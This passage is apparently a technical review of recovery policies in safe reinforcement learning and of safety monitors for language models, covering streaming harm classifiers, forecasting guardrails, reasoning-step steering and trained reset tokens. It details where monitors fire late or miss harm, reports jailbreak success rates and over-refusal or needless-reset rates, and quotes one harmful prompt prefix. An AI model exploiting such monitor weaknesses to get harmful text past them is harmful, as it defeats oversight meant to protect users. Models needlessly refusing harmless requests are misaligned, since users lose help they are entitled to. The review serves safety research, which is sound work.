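| Surgical robot | 0% | not run |

In most tasks, then, the typical failure was one that the critic had flagged but the recovery policy did not prevent. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because when recovery is hard to learn, the same alarm could be used to call a human supervisor. But they note that they count late alarms as failures of the recovery policy. The corridor robot that brakes 1 metre from the wall would be one such case, and a human called at that moment could not prevent the crash either. The figures don't separate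 late alarms from bad recoveries, and with a look-ahead of only a few steps, late alarms may well be common.

On the surgical robot the pattern was reversed. The critic had missed every violation, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

The researchers also tested the method on object extraction with parts removed one at a time. Performance fell sharply without pretraining on the recorded failures, but much less when the critic and recovery policy were frozen after pretraining. The method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, but got worse with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller set had the same proportion of violations, it contained only about 18 of them. The task policy almost never succeeded unless the software recorded the action that the task policy had proposed, instead of the recovery action, as the one that led to each outcome.

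### What Recovery RL does not promise

The paper leaves formal guarantees to future work. It argues informally that the agent will avoid regions where violations are likely if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the critic's score. In the experiments, both conditions fail. Even a perfect critic would not limit the total risk of an episode, because the threshold applies to each step separately, as in a per-action shield.

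The method also needs violations to learn from, so someone has to crash the robot or find recordings of crashes before training starts. Crashes can damage a physical machine, although a supervisor can choose how and where they happen. Harmful text is much easier to collect, since a developer can have a model generate it without showing it to anyone.

### Returning to the start

Recovery RL developed from an older method that trains the agent to undo what it has done. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes this method, which was meant to reduce how often a person has to reset a robot and its surroundings between attempts. The agent has a forward policy, which pursues the task, and a reset policy, which earns reward for returning to the starting state. The reset policy's critic scores every action the forward policy proposes. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset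 and 0 otherwise, the score is, apart from discounting, the probability that the agent can still get back. When the score falls below a minimum, the agent performs an "early abort" by skipping the action and handing control to the reset policy.

So this monitor requires evidence that the agent can recover, whereas Recovery RL's looks for signs of danger. The difference matters most in unfamiliar states. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ensemble of critics, usually 20, to avoid relying on one network's guess in those states. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, an agent with a single critic failed to learn and still needed many manual resets.

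With the ensemble, the agent needed half as many manual resets as standard training to learn the pushing task. On a simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward. In a small grid world, raising the minimum score from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. Setting the minimum too high could stop a cautious agent from exploring at all.

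Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Recovery RL addresses this by learning from recorded failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues also object that returning all the way to the start is often impractical or wasteful, so their recovery policy returns the agent only to a nearby safe state. Language generation involves a similar choice between restart and retraction.

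### Filtering actions without a fallback

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced the safety critic that Recovery RL uses. Its method, SQRL, filters the task policy's actions instead of using a recovery policy. It samples several actions, discards those above the risk threshold, and picks among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. The training objective also penalizes the critic's risk score, so the task policy gradually proposes fewer actions that the filter would reject.

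SQRL first trains the agent where failures are tolerable, then moves it to a harder task with the critic fixed. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second before learning to walk at 0.4. It fell in about 5% of attempts while learning the faster speed, roughly a third of the rate without a critic. In a task where a robot hand rotates a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but an unconstrained agent performed the task better.

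Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, every policy in the second stage stays below the threshold. The critic must be exact. The first stage must cover every state and action that occurs in the second. Every safe state must offer some safe action. And any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above the threshold, which rules out rare accidents. The researchers say they don't make these assumptions in their experiments, and a real robot would be unlikely to meet them.

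The choice of threshold matters too. In one navigation task, a threshold of 0.05 sent the agent on a long detour around two lava pits, while 0.2 let it take the narrow bridge between them. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares an SQRL-style critic with the true safe set of a simple moving object. The critic found most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

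A filter can only choose among actions that the task policy is likely to propose. If a robot has to do something unusual to escape, such as reversing out of a corner, a task policy trained to move forward may never propose it, but a separate recovery policy can. In the Recovery RL experiments, SQRL, which filters actions using the same critic, generally had a lower ratio of successes to violations than Recovery RL.

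### Making violations costly

The simplest alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward at every violation, but the designer has to guess its size. If the penalty is too small, some violations are still worthwhile, and if it is too large, the agent may avoid the task.

*Lagrangian methods* adjust the penalty during training. *SGPC* (2026) gives the standard form, with one critic $Q_r$ for reward, another $Q_c$ for cost, and a cost budget $d$:

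$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}[Q_r]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_c]-d\big).$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to increase reward minus the current penalty, and the second raises $\lambda$ if the expected cost is over budget or lowers it if the cost is under. These methods dominate safe reinforcement learning without a learned model, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025).

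Lagrangian methods raise the penalty $\lambda$ only after the policy has become too dangerous. By the time the policy has responded, $\lambda$ may be too high, so it falls and the violations return. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the resulting oscillations and frequent violations to this lag and to sensitivity to parameter settings. It uses ADRC, a technique from control engineering, to damp the oscillations, and reports up to 74% fewer violations.

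Penalties also took a lot of work to tune in the Recovery RL comparison. The best starting value of $\lambda$ for the Lagrangian method was 10 in one domain and 5,000 in another. The best fixed penalty ranged from 20 to 3,000. Even so, the researchers note how well the fixed penalty worked without the critic or the recorded failures.

### What newer work has changed

Several groups have since changed when the recovery policy takes over. A standard critic returns a risk score even for situations unlike its training data, and that score may be low only because the critic has seen no failures there. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a critic that outputs both a risk estimate and a measure of how much evidence supports it. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or there is little evidence.

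They compared it with an SQRL-style critic that used the same recovery policy. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training.

| Task | SQRL-style critic | New critic, risk only | New critic, risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 220 | 234 | 154 |
| Moving a nut onto a peg (simulated) | 358 | 360 | 310 |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 35 | 32 | 15 |

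The new critic was no better than the old one when it triggered recovery on risk alone, so almost all of the improvement came from treating uncertainty as a reason to switch to recovery. Both critics still became less accurate when the researchers changed the scene's appearance and layout. In the block task, balanced accuracy (where guessing would score 0.5) fell from 0.85 to 0.66 for the SQRL-style critic and from 0.93 to 0.80 for the new one. On the altered nut task, the new critic caught only 48% of the attempts that ended in failure. Shithil and Liu do not claim to prevent all violations.

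*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic's long-range estimate with a learned model that simulates the next few steps and adds up the predicted violations. It trains the recovery policy on demonstrations of escapes from near-failure, then freezes it because the agent encounters too few failures during later training to improve the policy. On a real robot arm, the method reduced failures that needed human intervention by 73.1%. The success of a frozen recovery policy fits the earlier finding that Recovery RL loses little when its safety components stop learning.

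None of this helps much if the recovery policy itself is weak. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated walking robots with a ready-made recovery controller that took over whenever the body strayed too far from its upright pose. The method also corrects for the controller's influence on the training data, and it led to 21 to 255 times fewer falls than ordinary training. On the Ant robot, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate on the easiest robot. There, SafeExplorer reached the target reward in all ten runs, while none of the five comparison methods reached it in any run. One of the five used Recovery RL's rule for handling training data, but with the fixed trigger instead of a learned critic, so the result doesn't test all of Recovery RL.

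*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses the missing guarantees. It changes what the critic measures in two ways. First, a violation counts the same whenever it happens, instead of counting less the later it occurs. Second, the score measures the risk of taking an action and then following the recovery policy. Recovery RL's score includes risks that the task policy might take later, so it can flag an action after which the recovery policy could easily have kept the agent safe.

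To keep small risks from adding up, Goodall and Belardinelli give each step $t$ its own threshold $\varepsilon_t$ and require the thresholds to sum to no more than the total acceptable risk $\varepsilon$. They prove that the probability of a violation stays within $\varepsilon$, whatever the task policy does, if the recovery policy is safe enough from the start and every check is correct. When the agent must learn the checks from experience, the guarantee holds only after the agent has tried every action in every state many times, or in the limit of endless training. In small test environments, the method met its safety targets in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger of these environments. For problems with too many states to list, the guarantee depends on an accurate learned model.

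Dividing the risk this way over many steps requires a very accurate critic. If an acceptable total risk of 5% were spread evenly over a 1,000-token answer, each token would get a threshold of 0.005%, and the critic would have to be accurate at that scale. Goodall and Belardinelli consider an even split too cautious for most purposes. In practice, they subtract only each step's immediate risk from the total and carry the remainder forward. This permits more actions but still requires estimating very small risks reliably.

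## When to switch: detecting harm or forecasting it

Recovery RL's critic estimates how likely a violation is if the agent keeps using its current mix of task and recovery policies. A state is *recoverable* if some policy can still avoid a violation from there, and the safe set consists of these states. A high score is not enough to tell whether a state is recoverable, because that depends on the best policy available to the agent.

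Pandya and colleagues built a guardrail for language-model agents around this definition. Other groups have built monitors for ordinary text that raise an alarm before any harmful words appear. Most of these instead estimate whether the model will cause harm if nobody intervenes.

### The closest approach to failure

Let $\ell(s)$ be the margin of a state, its distance from the failure set, with a minus sign if the state is inside the set. The *safety value function* records the closest approach to failure under the best policy:

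$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t),\qquad \text{safe set}=\{s: V(s)\ge 0\}.$$

For each policy, the minimum is the system's smallest distance from failure over time. The maximum then selects the policy for which that distance is largest.

The corridor robot is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, so its margin is 3. Full braking would stop it after 2 metres, so $V=1$. At 1.5 metres from the wall and the same speed, the margin is still positive, but even full braking would take the robot half a metre past the wall, so $V=-0.5$. A monitor that checked only the margin would let the robot continue in both cases. The value function also has a natural threshold at zero, whereas Recovery RL's threshold needs tuning.

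To learn this function, Pandya and colleagues train a network to satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s')+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The minimum carries the worst margin back from later steps to earlier ones, and the maximum assumes the best possible action at every later step. Without the discount $\gamma$, standard learning algorithms might not converge.

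As in Recovery RL, the discount limits how far ahead the score can predict failure. Suppose a system that is bound to fail keeps a margin of $m$ until it fails, then stays at $-m$. Under this equation, its score $k$ steps before failure is $m(1-2\gamma^k)$, which is negative only when $\gamma^k$ exceeds one half. The researchers used a discount of 0.99, which gives 68 steps of warning, compared with 2 to 8 for Recovery RL's settings.

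### A guardrail for agents

The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, is a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained it so that its score for each possible next token is the value $Q$. The fallback chooses the token with the highest score, and a negative score for a proposed action triggers the switch. When an action takes several tokens, the discount applies once per action, because discounting every token would make the scores shrink toward zero.

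The main test used a simulated car that moves at a constant 10 metres per second towards a goal, past two round obstacles. Every half second, the agent reads a text description of the scene and steers left, right or straight. It cannot brake, so refusing to act does not keep it safe. For this task, the researchers added the distance to the goal to the training equation. A positive score then means that some policy can reach the goal without a collision, so driving in safe circles is not enough.

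ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. A privileged version, which received the car's exact position and heading instead of text, succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. Some of those failures may have been unavoidable if the car started in a position it could not recover from. Without training for the task, GPT-4o succeeded in 31.7% of runs and GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, in 39.5%.

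In the second test, the agent could remove up to five items from a shopping cart to bring the total to $50 or less. Suppose a cart holds five items at $20 and five at $8. Removing the five expensive items leaves $40. If the agent removes an $8 item first, the total falls from $140 to $132, which looks like progress, but the lowest total it can reach with four more removals is $52, so the cart is now unrecoverable. An untrained Llama model made this kind of mistake in one of the published examples. The test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven (87.5%), the same model before training succeeded with five (62.5%), and GPT-4o succeeded with seven without this training.

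In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The researchers supplied the correct steering choice, so the test measured how well ReGuard could word a warning. ReGuard interrupted at 62% of steps.

### Why a next-step monitor fired too late

Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a well-known safety classifier. They trained the monitor on 200,000 driving steps, each labelled by whether the next state was a failure. The run ended whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The monitor had the lowest failure rate of all the guardrails, but only because the simulation stopped before the crash. The agent reached the goal no more often with this monitor than with no guardrail.

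The researchers then gave the same monitor a good fallback, which had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. Success still did not improve substantially, because the alarm came too late. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres and the obstacles have a radius of 10 metres, so a car heading for the centre of an obstacle has to start turning about 8.4 metres from the obstacle's edge. The car travels 5 metres between decisions, so the next-step monitor gives no alarm until 5 metres or less remain, when even a perfect driver would crash.

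ReGuard's own monitor had a less obvious weakness. The researchers first compared it with the privileged version on whether any policy could still succeed from each state. The two agreed almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 combines *precision*, the share of positive classifications that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true cases that the classifier finds.) The researchers then compared how the monitor classified individual actions with what happened when ReGuard's fallback took over afterwards. The monitor had approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback kept the car safe, but had flagged only 56% of those after which the fallback failed.

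So the monitor passed 44% of the actions from which ReGuard could not recover. A better driver could probably have recovered from many of them. The training equation assumes the best action at every later step, but the trained fallback does not always take it. RECREG avoids this mismatch by scoring the risk of an action followed by the actual recovery policy. A switch can work only if the fallback that takes over can recover from the current state.

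### Does text have a point of no return?

A language model can end its answer at any token, so if stopping is safe, which is not always true, every prefix without a violation is recoverable. In that case, text has no counterpart to the robot's braking distance, and the value function stays at or above zero until the harmful passage.

There are still practical reasons to raise an alarm earlier. A monitor may recognise harm only several tokens after it begins, by which time a reader may have seen it. Developers may also want a fallback that keeps helping the user, which is harder than stopping and can fail.

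### Detecting harm in the text so far

Safety classifiers trained on complete answers do poorly on partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete answers and then applied it to answers as they grew. The model wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless answers, perhaps partly because every new token is another chance for a false alarm.

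Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual tokens. A language model marked the harmful sentences in 29,000 prompts and answers, and software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. This method is crude, but the researchers found it more reliable than having a language model pick out the harmful words. During training, the monitor also classifies the whole answer, and it is penalized if it classifies an answer as harmful without flagging any token. In use, generation stops once the monitor has flagged $k$ tokens.

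The 7-billion-parameter monitor reached an average F1 of 97.5% across harmful and harmless answers. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. A larger $k$ raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.91.

An alarm after 10% of an answer could still be too early or too late, depending on where the harm begins. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers. They then ran the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream, another monitor trained on token labels. Both stopped near the beginning much more often than harm began there, which means many stops came before any unsafe text. Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops to overfitting, with the monitors reacting to isolated keywords.

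Their own monitor, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It starts from a classifier for finished text and uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks the classifier's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. The researchers select the features, typically 32, that best distinguish unsafe examples from safe ones. At each token, the monitor adds up their weighted activity and stops the answer if the sum passes a threshold. The overall distribution of its stopping positions closely matched that of the human marks, but this does not establish how close each stop was to the mark in the same answer.

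NExT-Guard's average F1 on answers was 84.3%, compared with 77.0% for the best competing streaming monitor. Nearly all of that advantage came from one of three datasets, where it scored 88.8% against 63.7%. On another it was about 3 points worse.

Stopping before the first unsafe token may be correct. All 300 answers turned unsafe, so the early stops prevented harm. These stops could reflect a good forecast or a reaction to a suspicious word, and only tests on harmless answers with similar openings can show which.

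### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a monitor called StreamGuard to make such forecasts. For a prompt $x$ and a prefix $y_{\le t}$, they have other language models write $M$ continuations $\tilde y^{(m)}$. A safety classifier scores each completed answer from 0 to 1, and the training target is the average:

$$\hat v_t=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{harm}\big(x,\ y_{\le t},\ \tilde y^{(m)}\big).$$

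During training, the main version uses 16 continuations, four from each of four models. In use, the monitor predicts the average score without generating continuations. The monitors the researchers timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. A prefix such as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it should get a high score because most continuations would supply them.

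This is close to an undiscounted safety critic for the task policy. It estimates what ordinary generation will probably do, so recovery may still be easy when the score is high.

In a timing test on 813 unsafe answers, an alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. StreamGuard was on time for 92.6% of the answers, late for 2.5% and missed 4.9%. The strict setting of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the point where the text has already become unsafe, was on time for 89.9%, late for 2.2% and missed 7.9%. Both flagged about 4.5% of harmless answers in a separate test built around suspicious-sounding requests, so StreamGuard's advantage did not come from raising more false alarms.

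But the timing test gives a monitor few chances to forecast harm, because the first sentence is already unsafe in 91% of the answers. A monitor can do well on those answers by recognising a harmful opening, or even by judging the request.

The researchers also replaced the average in the training target with the highest or the lowest of the 16 scores.

| Training target | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
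|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The lowest score comes closest of the three to testing recoverability, because it stays low as long as one sampled continuation is harmless. It produced the fewest false alarms and by far the most late alarms. This is expected for text, where a safe continuation usually exists until the harm begins.

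The forecast also depends on which models generate the continuations. With Llama continuations alone, 93.8% of alarms were on time, compared with 85.9% with Qwen continuations alone.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecast to check alarms rather than to raise them. A phrase such as "how to overdose" can trigger a streaming monitor even when the answer is about preventing overdoses. When the monitor flags a token, a second process predicts a summary of the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole answer, and gives its own verdict. Generation ends only if that verdict is also "unsafe".

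The table compares the system with and without the second verdict. Over-refusal is the share of sensitive but harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. Attack success is the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that still produce harmful content.

| Protected model | Over-refusal without forecast | Over-refusal with forecast | Attack success without forecast | Attack success with forecast |
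|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.71% | 7.20% | 12.03% | 12.51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.87% | 9.37% | 6.46% | 6.35% |

The forecast therefore removed more than half of the false alarms while missing almost no additional attacks. It cannot catch anything that the first monitor misses, since it runs only after an alarm. Generation also continues while the forecast runs, so a reader could see more harmful text before the system stops it, unless the software holds that text back.

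### Reachability in the model's hidden states

*Reachability analysis* is the branch of control theory that computes which states lead to failure. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply it to a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token. They define the *backward reachable tube* as the set of states from which no control can keep the model out of the failure set. All other states form the safe set. They count text as a failure if a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets judges it offensive.

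The function they actually compute leaves out the choice of control. It is the lowest future margin if the model always picks its most probable token and nobody intervenes. A negative score means that ordinary generation will lead to offensive text, which is the same kind of forecast StreamGuard makes.

The main version gave 7 to 10 tokens of warning on average. Its first correct alarm came at around token 7 to 12, depending on the model. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, it caught 98.5% of offensive answers but also flagged 25.0% of inoffensive ones. A simpler version, trained only on the verdict for the finished answer, raised its first alarm about three tokens later on that model but gave fewer false alarms. It caught 96.0% of offensive answers and flagged 16.0% of inoffensive ones.

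Karnik and Bansal also used the score to steer the model's answers. When the score fell too low, their software tried small random changes to the hidden state and kept the one with the best score. Among prompts that had led to offensive answers, this made between 54% and 85% of the answers inoffensive, depending on the model. The monitor's negative score had marked those answers as heading for failure, but they were still recoverable. However, the classifier used to measure success also supplied the training signal, and steering sometimes made the text worse, as in one answer that asked the reader to imagine being a snowstorm.

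### Correcting the first few reasoning steps

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) introduces SafeThink, a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. SafeThink scores each reasoning step with a safety classifier. If a step scores too low, SafeThink discards it, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely", and has the model write a new one.

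On one set of jailbreaks, this method reduced attack success against LlamaV-o1 from 63.33% to 5.74%. On another, the rate for R1-Onevision fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. The method hardly affected ordinary reasoning, as accuracy on a visual mathematics test fell only from 65.20% to 65.00%. When the researchers allowed corrections only in the first few steps, correcting the first one to three was usually enough to keep the rest safe.

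They suggest that a jailbreak sets the model's plan early and that the later steps elaborate on it. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment varied only how long the corrections continued, not when they began. It therefore does not show that late reasoning cannot be corrected.

A second experiment bears more directly on recoverability. At an unsafe point in the reasoning, Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 possible next steps from the unmodified model and kept the safest, which still fell below the safety threshold. With the phrase inserted, as few as two samples were enough to reach the threshold. Whether the same prefix was recoverable therefore depended, in practice, on the fallback. SQRL's action filter in robotics has the same limitation as resampling from the unmodified model.

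The phrase may work less well elsewhere because the researchers selected it using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks they tested the method on. The attacks in those benchmarks were also not designed to defeat it.

### A chemistry answer that turns harmful in its last line

Suppose a user asks about the chemistry of a household cleaner, and the model writes 40 sentences. The first 39 could come from a school textbook, and the last explains how to turn the cleaner into a poison.

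The answer is recoverable after sentence 39, since the model can stop there or end differently, so a monitor that tested only for recoverability would not intervene sooner. A detector such as the Streaming Content Monitor has to find the harm within the last sentence. If it requires several flagged words, a short sentence may not contain enough, and if the text appears word by word, the user may read the important part before the alarm.

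A forecasting monitor's response depends on how often the model would end the answer this way. If one of 16 continuations includes the poison, the average score is about 0.06 and the monitor does not intervene. That estimate is reasonable, but it does not help in the one case where the harm occurs. If nearly all continuations include the poison, an accurate forecaster may stop the answer in the first sentence, and the user loses 39 harmless sentences. SafeThink's early corrections would not start if the first reasoning steps looked harmless.

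The timing benchmark contains few answers like this because its unsafe text often comes in the first sentence. Li and colleagues give a milder example, an answer that begins by condemning poaching and then, after the word "However", offers a step-by-step guide to it. Their monitor detected the shift, but the guide gave it many more words to flag than a single closing sentence would.

For the chemistry answer, delaying the text by one sentence would probably help more than a better forecast. The software could check all of sentence 40 before showing it, and the user would keep the first 39.

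## Discarding an answer and starting again

If the software holds an answer back until it is complete, a model can withdraw it at any point before release. To let models do this, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a *reset token* to the vocabulary and trained models to produce it when an answer has turned harmful. The software then deletes everything before the token, and the user sees only what comes after it.

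In the example of the neighbour's house, a model trained this way could produce the reset token after its three harmful sentences and then write a refusal. The user would receive only the refusal.

Most safety training tries to stop the model from starting a harmful answer. But the training data cover only a small sample of the ways to phrase a harmful request, mostly in English, so some requests will always get through. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a model can recognise harm more easily once part of the answer exists.

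### Training the model to reset

Each safety example consists of a request $x$, a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$. Developers often already have such pairs because they collect several answers to a request and ask people to judge them. Ordinary fine-tuning discards the unsafe answer, but this method uses it as the situation the model has to recover from.

The software first cuts the unsafe answer $y^-$ short. It tries random prefixes of the answer until the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labels one unsafe. A model trained only on complete answers would learn to reset too late, but a prefix of two or three words might contain no sign of harm.

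This procedure can accept any prefix the classifier flags as unsafe, not just the shortest. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the classifier flags every prefix of 20 tokens or more. If the software draws all lengths with equal probability, the accepted prefix will average about 60 tokens. The model therefore practises resetting at many points after the harm has begun, which may help when it misses the first opportunity.

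Supervised fine-tuning then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(R\oplus y^+\mid x\oplus \text{prefix}(y^-))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big],$$

where $R$ is the reset token and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The first term makes the reset and the safe answer more probable after an unsafe prefix. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the safe answer. The unsafe prefix appears only to the right of the bar, as text the model is given, so training does not make the model more likely to write it. On the left of the bar, it would teach the model to open with something harmful and then take it back.

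Next comes direct preference optimisation, with two kinds of pairs. The preferred answer stands to the left of the sign $\succ$:

$$\text{prefix}(y^-)\oplus R\oplus y^+\ \succ\ y^-,\qquad\qquad y^+\ \succ\ \text{prefix}(y^+)\oplus R\oplus y^-.$$

The first kind rewards a reset that replaces a harmful answer with a safe one. The second discourages the model from resetting when it has begun well.

DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two answers, each measured against a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both answers in a pair begin with the same prefix, so the prefix cancels. If $p$ is the unsafe prefix and $r$ the rest of the unsafe answer, the first kind of pair leaves

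$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(R\oplus y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R\oplus y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x,p)}.$$

This stage trains the model to choose between resetting and continuing at one particular point in the text, so it doesn't reward writing the unsafe prefix either.

In the second kind of pair, the rejected answer contains a needless reset but also ends in harmful text, so the model can learn to avoid it because of the harm alone. Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative in which the reset leads from one safe answer to another, which would penalise the needless reset itself. They left it out for simplicity, and their trained models do make needless resets.

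### What the software deletes and the model keeps

When the answer is complete, the software looks for the reset token. If it finds one, it deletes everything up to and including the token. If there are several, which is rare, it keeps only the text after the last one.

Zhang and colleagues assume at most one reset per answer, which let them use standard training algorithms. An earlier method let models delete individual tokens any number of times, which required treating generation as a decision process with deletions. Zhang and colleagues also found that one reset was usually enough, because the answers after a reset were almost always safe.

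The deleted text is hidden from the reader but stays in the model's context, so the model writes its second answer from the state $(x,p,R)$, not from $x$ alone. Zhang and colleagues think the failed draft can help the model write something safer. Keeping the draft also prevents an endless loop. If a model that always picks the most probable token were sent back to the request alone, it would write the same draft and reset again.

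### Results on plainly harmful requests

The experiments used two small models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers started from the versions without safety training so that it would not affect the comparison. They used 12,260 pairs of answers to general requests and 1,367 safety pairs. An even mix of the two made the models much less helpful without a meaningful gain in safety. The baseline models were trained on the same data but without resets.

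The researchers tested the models on 1,033 harmful requests from four public datasets. The models always chose the most probable token, and Llama Guard 2 classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Helpfulness scores come from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on subjects such as mathematics and writing.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers | Answers with a reset | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
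| Gemma, fine-tuning, no resets | 10.6% | – | 5.05 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning with resets | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.88 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning and DPO, no resets | 10.8% | – | 5.20 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning and DPO with resets | 6.1% | 60.6% | 4.96 |
| Llama, fine-tuning, no resets | 5.3% | – | 6.67 |
| Llama, fine-tuning with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.82 |
| Llama, fine-tuning and DPO, no resets | 5.2% | – | 6.68 |
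| Llama, fine-tuning and DPO with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% | 7.12 |

After both fine-tuning and preference training, resets reduced Llama's unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5%, or from about 54 requests to 15. Gemma improved less, and its unsafe rate rose from 5% to 8% on one of the four datasets. Fine-tuning alone achieved little because the models rarely used the reset token until after preference training.

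The paper's abstract gives a starting rate of 6.1% for Llama and describes the new model as four times as safe. The published conference version repeats the 6.1%, but its table lists 5.2%, which would make the new model about three and a half times as safe. The main text uses 5.3%, the rate after fine-tuning alone. Since 6.1% is the rate for Gemma with resets, the figure in the abstract probably came from the wrong row.

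A more serious concern is that the same judge, Llama Guard 2, filtered the safety data, picked the unsafe prefixes and scored the final answers. If it misses a kind of harm, the model isn't trained to reset from it, and the test doesn't count it as a failure. The baseline had the same filtered data and judge, but only the reset model trained on prefixes the judge had selected.

### Needless resets and their cost

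Llama answered about 5% of the test requests harmfully without the token, but reset on about 50% with it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these resets were false alarms. In one published example, the model refuses a request, discards the refusal and writes another one. In another, a user requests a manifesto calling on workers to commit violence, and the model resets after writing only "Sure". The draft contains nothing harmful yet, so the request or a prediction of the rest of the answer must have triggered the reset.

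The model also sometimes fails to reset when it should. For example, it wrote the threats without resetting when asked for a message in which a film director threatens an actor's career to obtain sex.

On the harmful test requests, resets delayed the first word of the final answer by about a second on average and reduced the rate of useful text by about 12%. Both models almost never reset during the tests unrelated to safety, so resets slow everyday use very little. However, a service that shows words as the model generates them may show a draft that the model later discards. To hide every discarded draft, the service has to wait until the answer is complete, which takes much longer than a second when the answer is long.

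An operator can make resets rarer by adding a negative number $b$, called a *logit bias*, to the token's score. When the model always picks the most probable token, it resets in state $s$ if

$$\log p(R\mid s)+b\ >\ \max_{y\neq R}\ \log p(y\mid s).$$

At $b=-5$, the reset token has to be about 148 times as probable as the best alternative to be chosen. This setting removed most of the delay and most of the loss in throughput, while safety stayed about the same. Many of the resets it suppressed were therefore probably unnecessary.

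At $b=-20$, a reset requires a ratio of about 485 million, so few occur. The rate of unsafe answers doubled to roughly 3%, still well below the baseline's 5.2%. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the training and would remain if the model never reset.

### Several attempts at the same request

Most chatbots choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. With sampling, the baseline models became much less safe, while the reset models became only slightly less safe. The table also shows how often at least one of ten answers was unsafe, the relevant measure when a malicious user keeps trying.

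| Model | Unsafe, most probable tokens | Unsafe, one random sample | At least one unsafe in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no resets | 10.8% | 25.2% | over 80% |
| Gemma, with resets | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |
| Llama, no resets | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama, with resets | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |

This may be because sampling gives the model many opportunities to reset. A 1% chance of resetting at every token gives about an 87% chance of at least one reset over 200 tokens, whereas a model that always takes the most probable token would never reset if the probability stayed at 1%. Even so, Zhang and colleagues consider the failure rates over repeated attempts far from what users expect.

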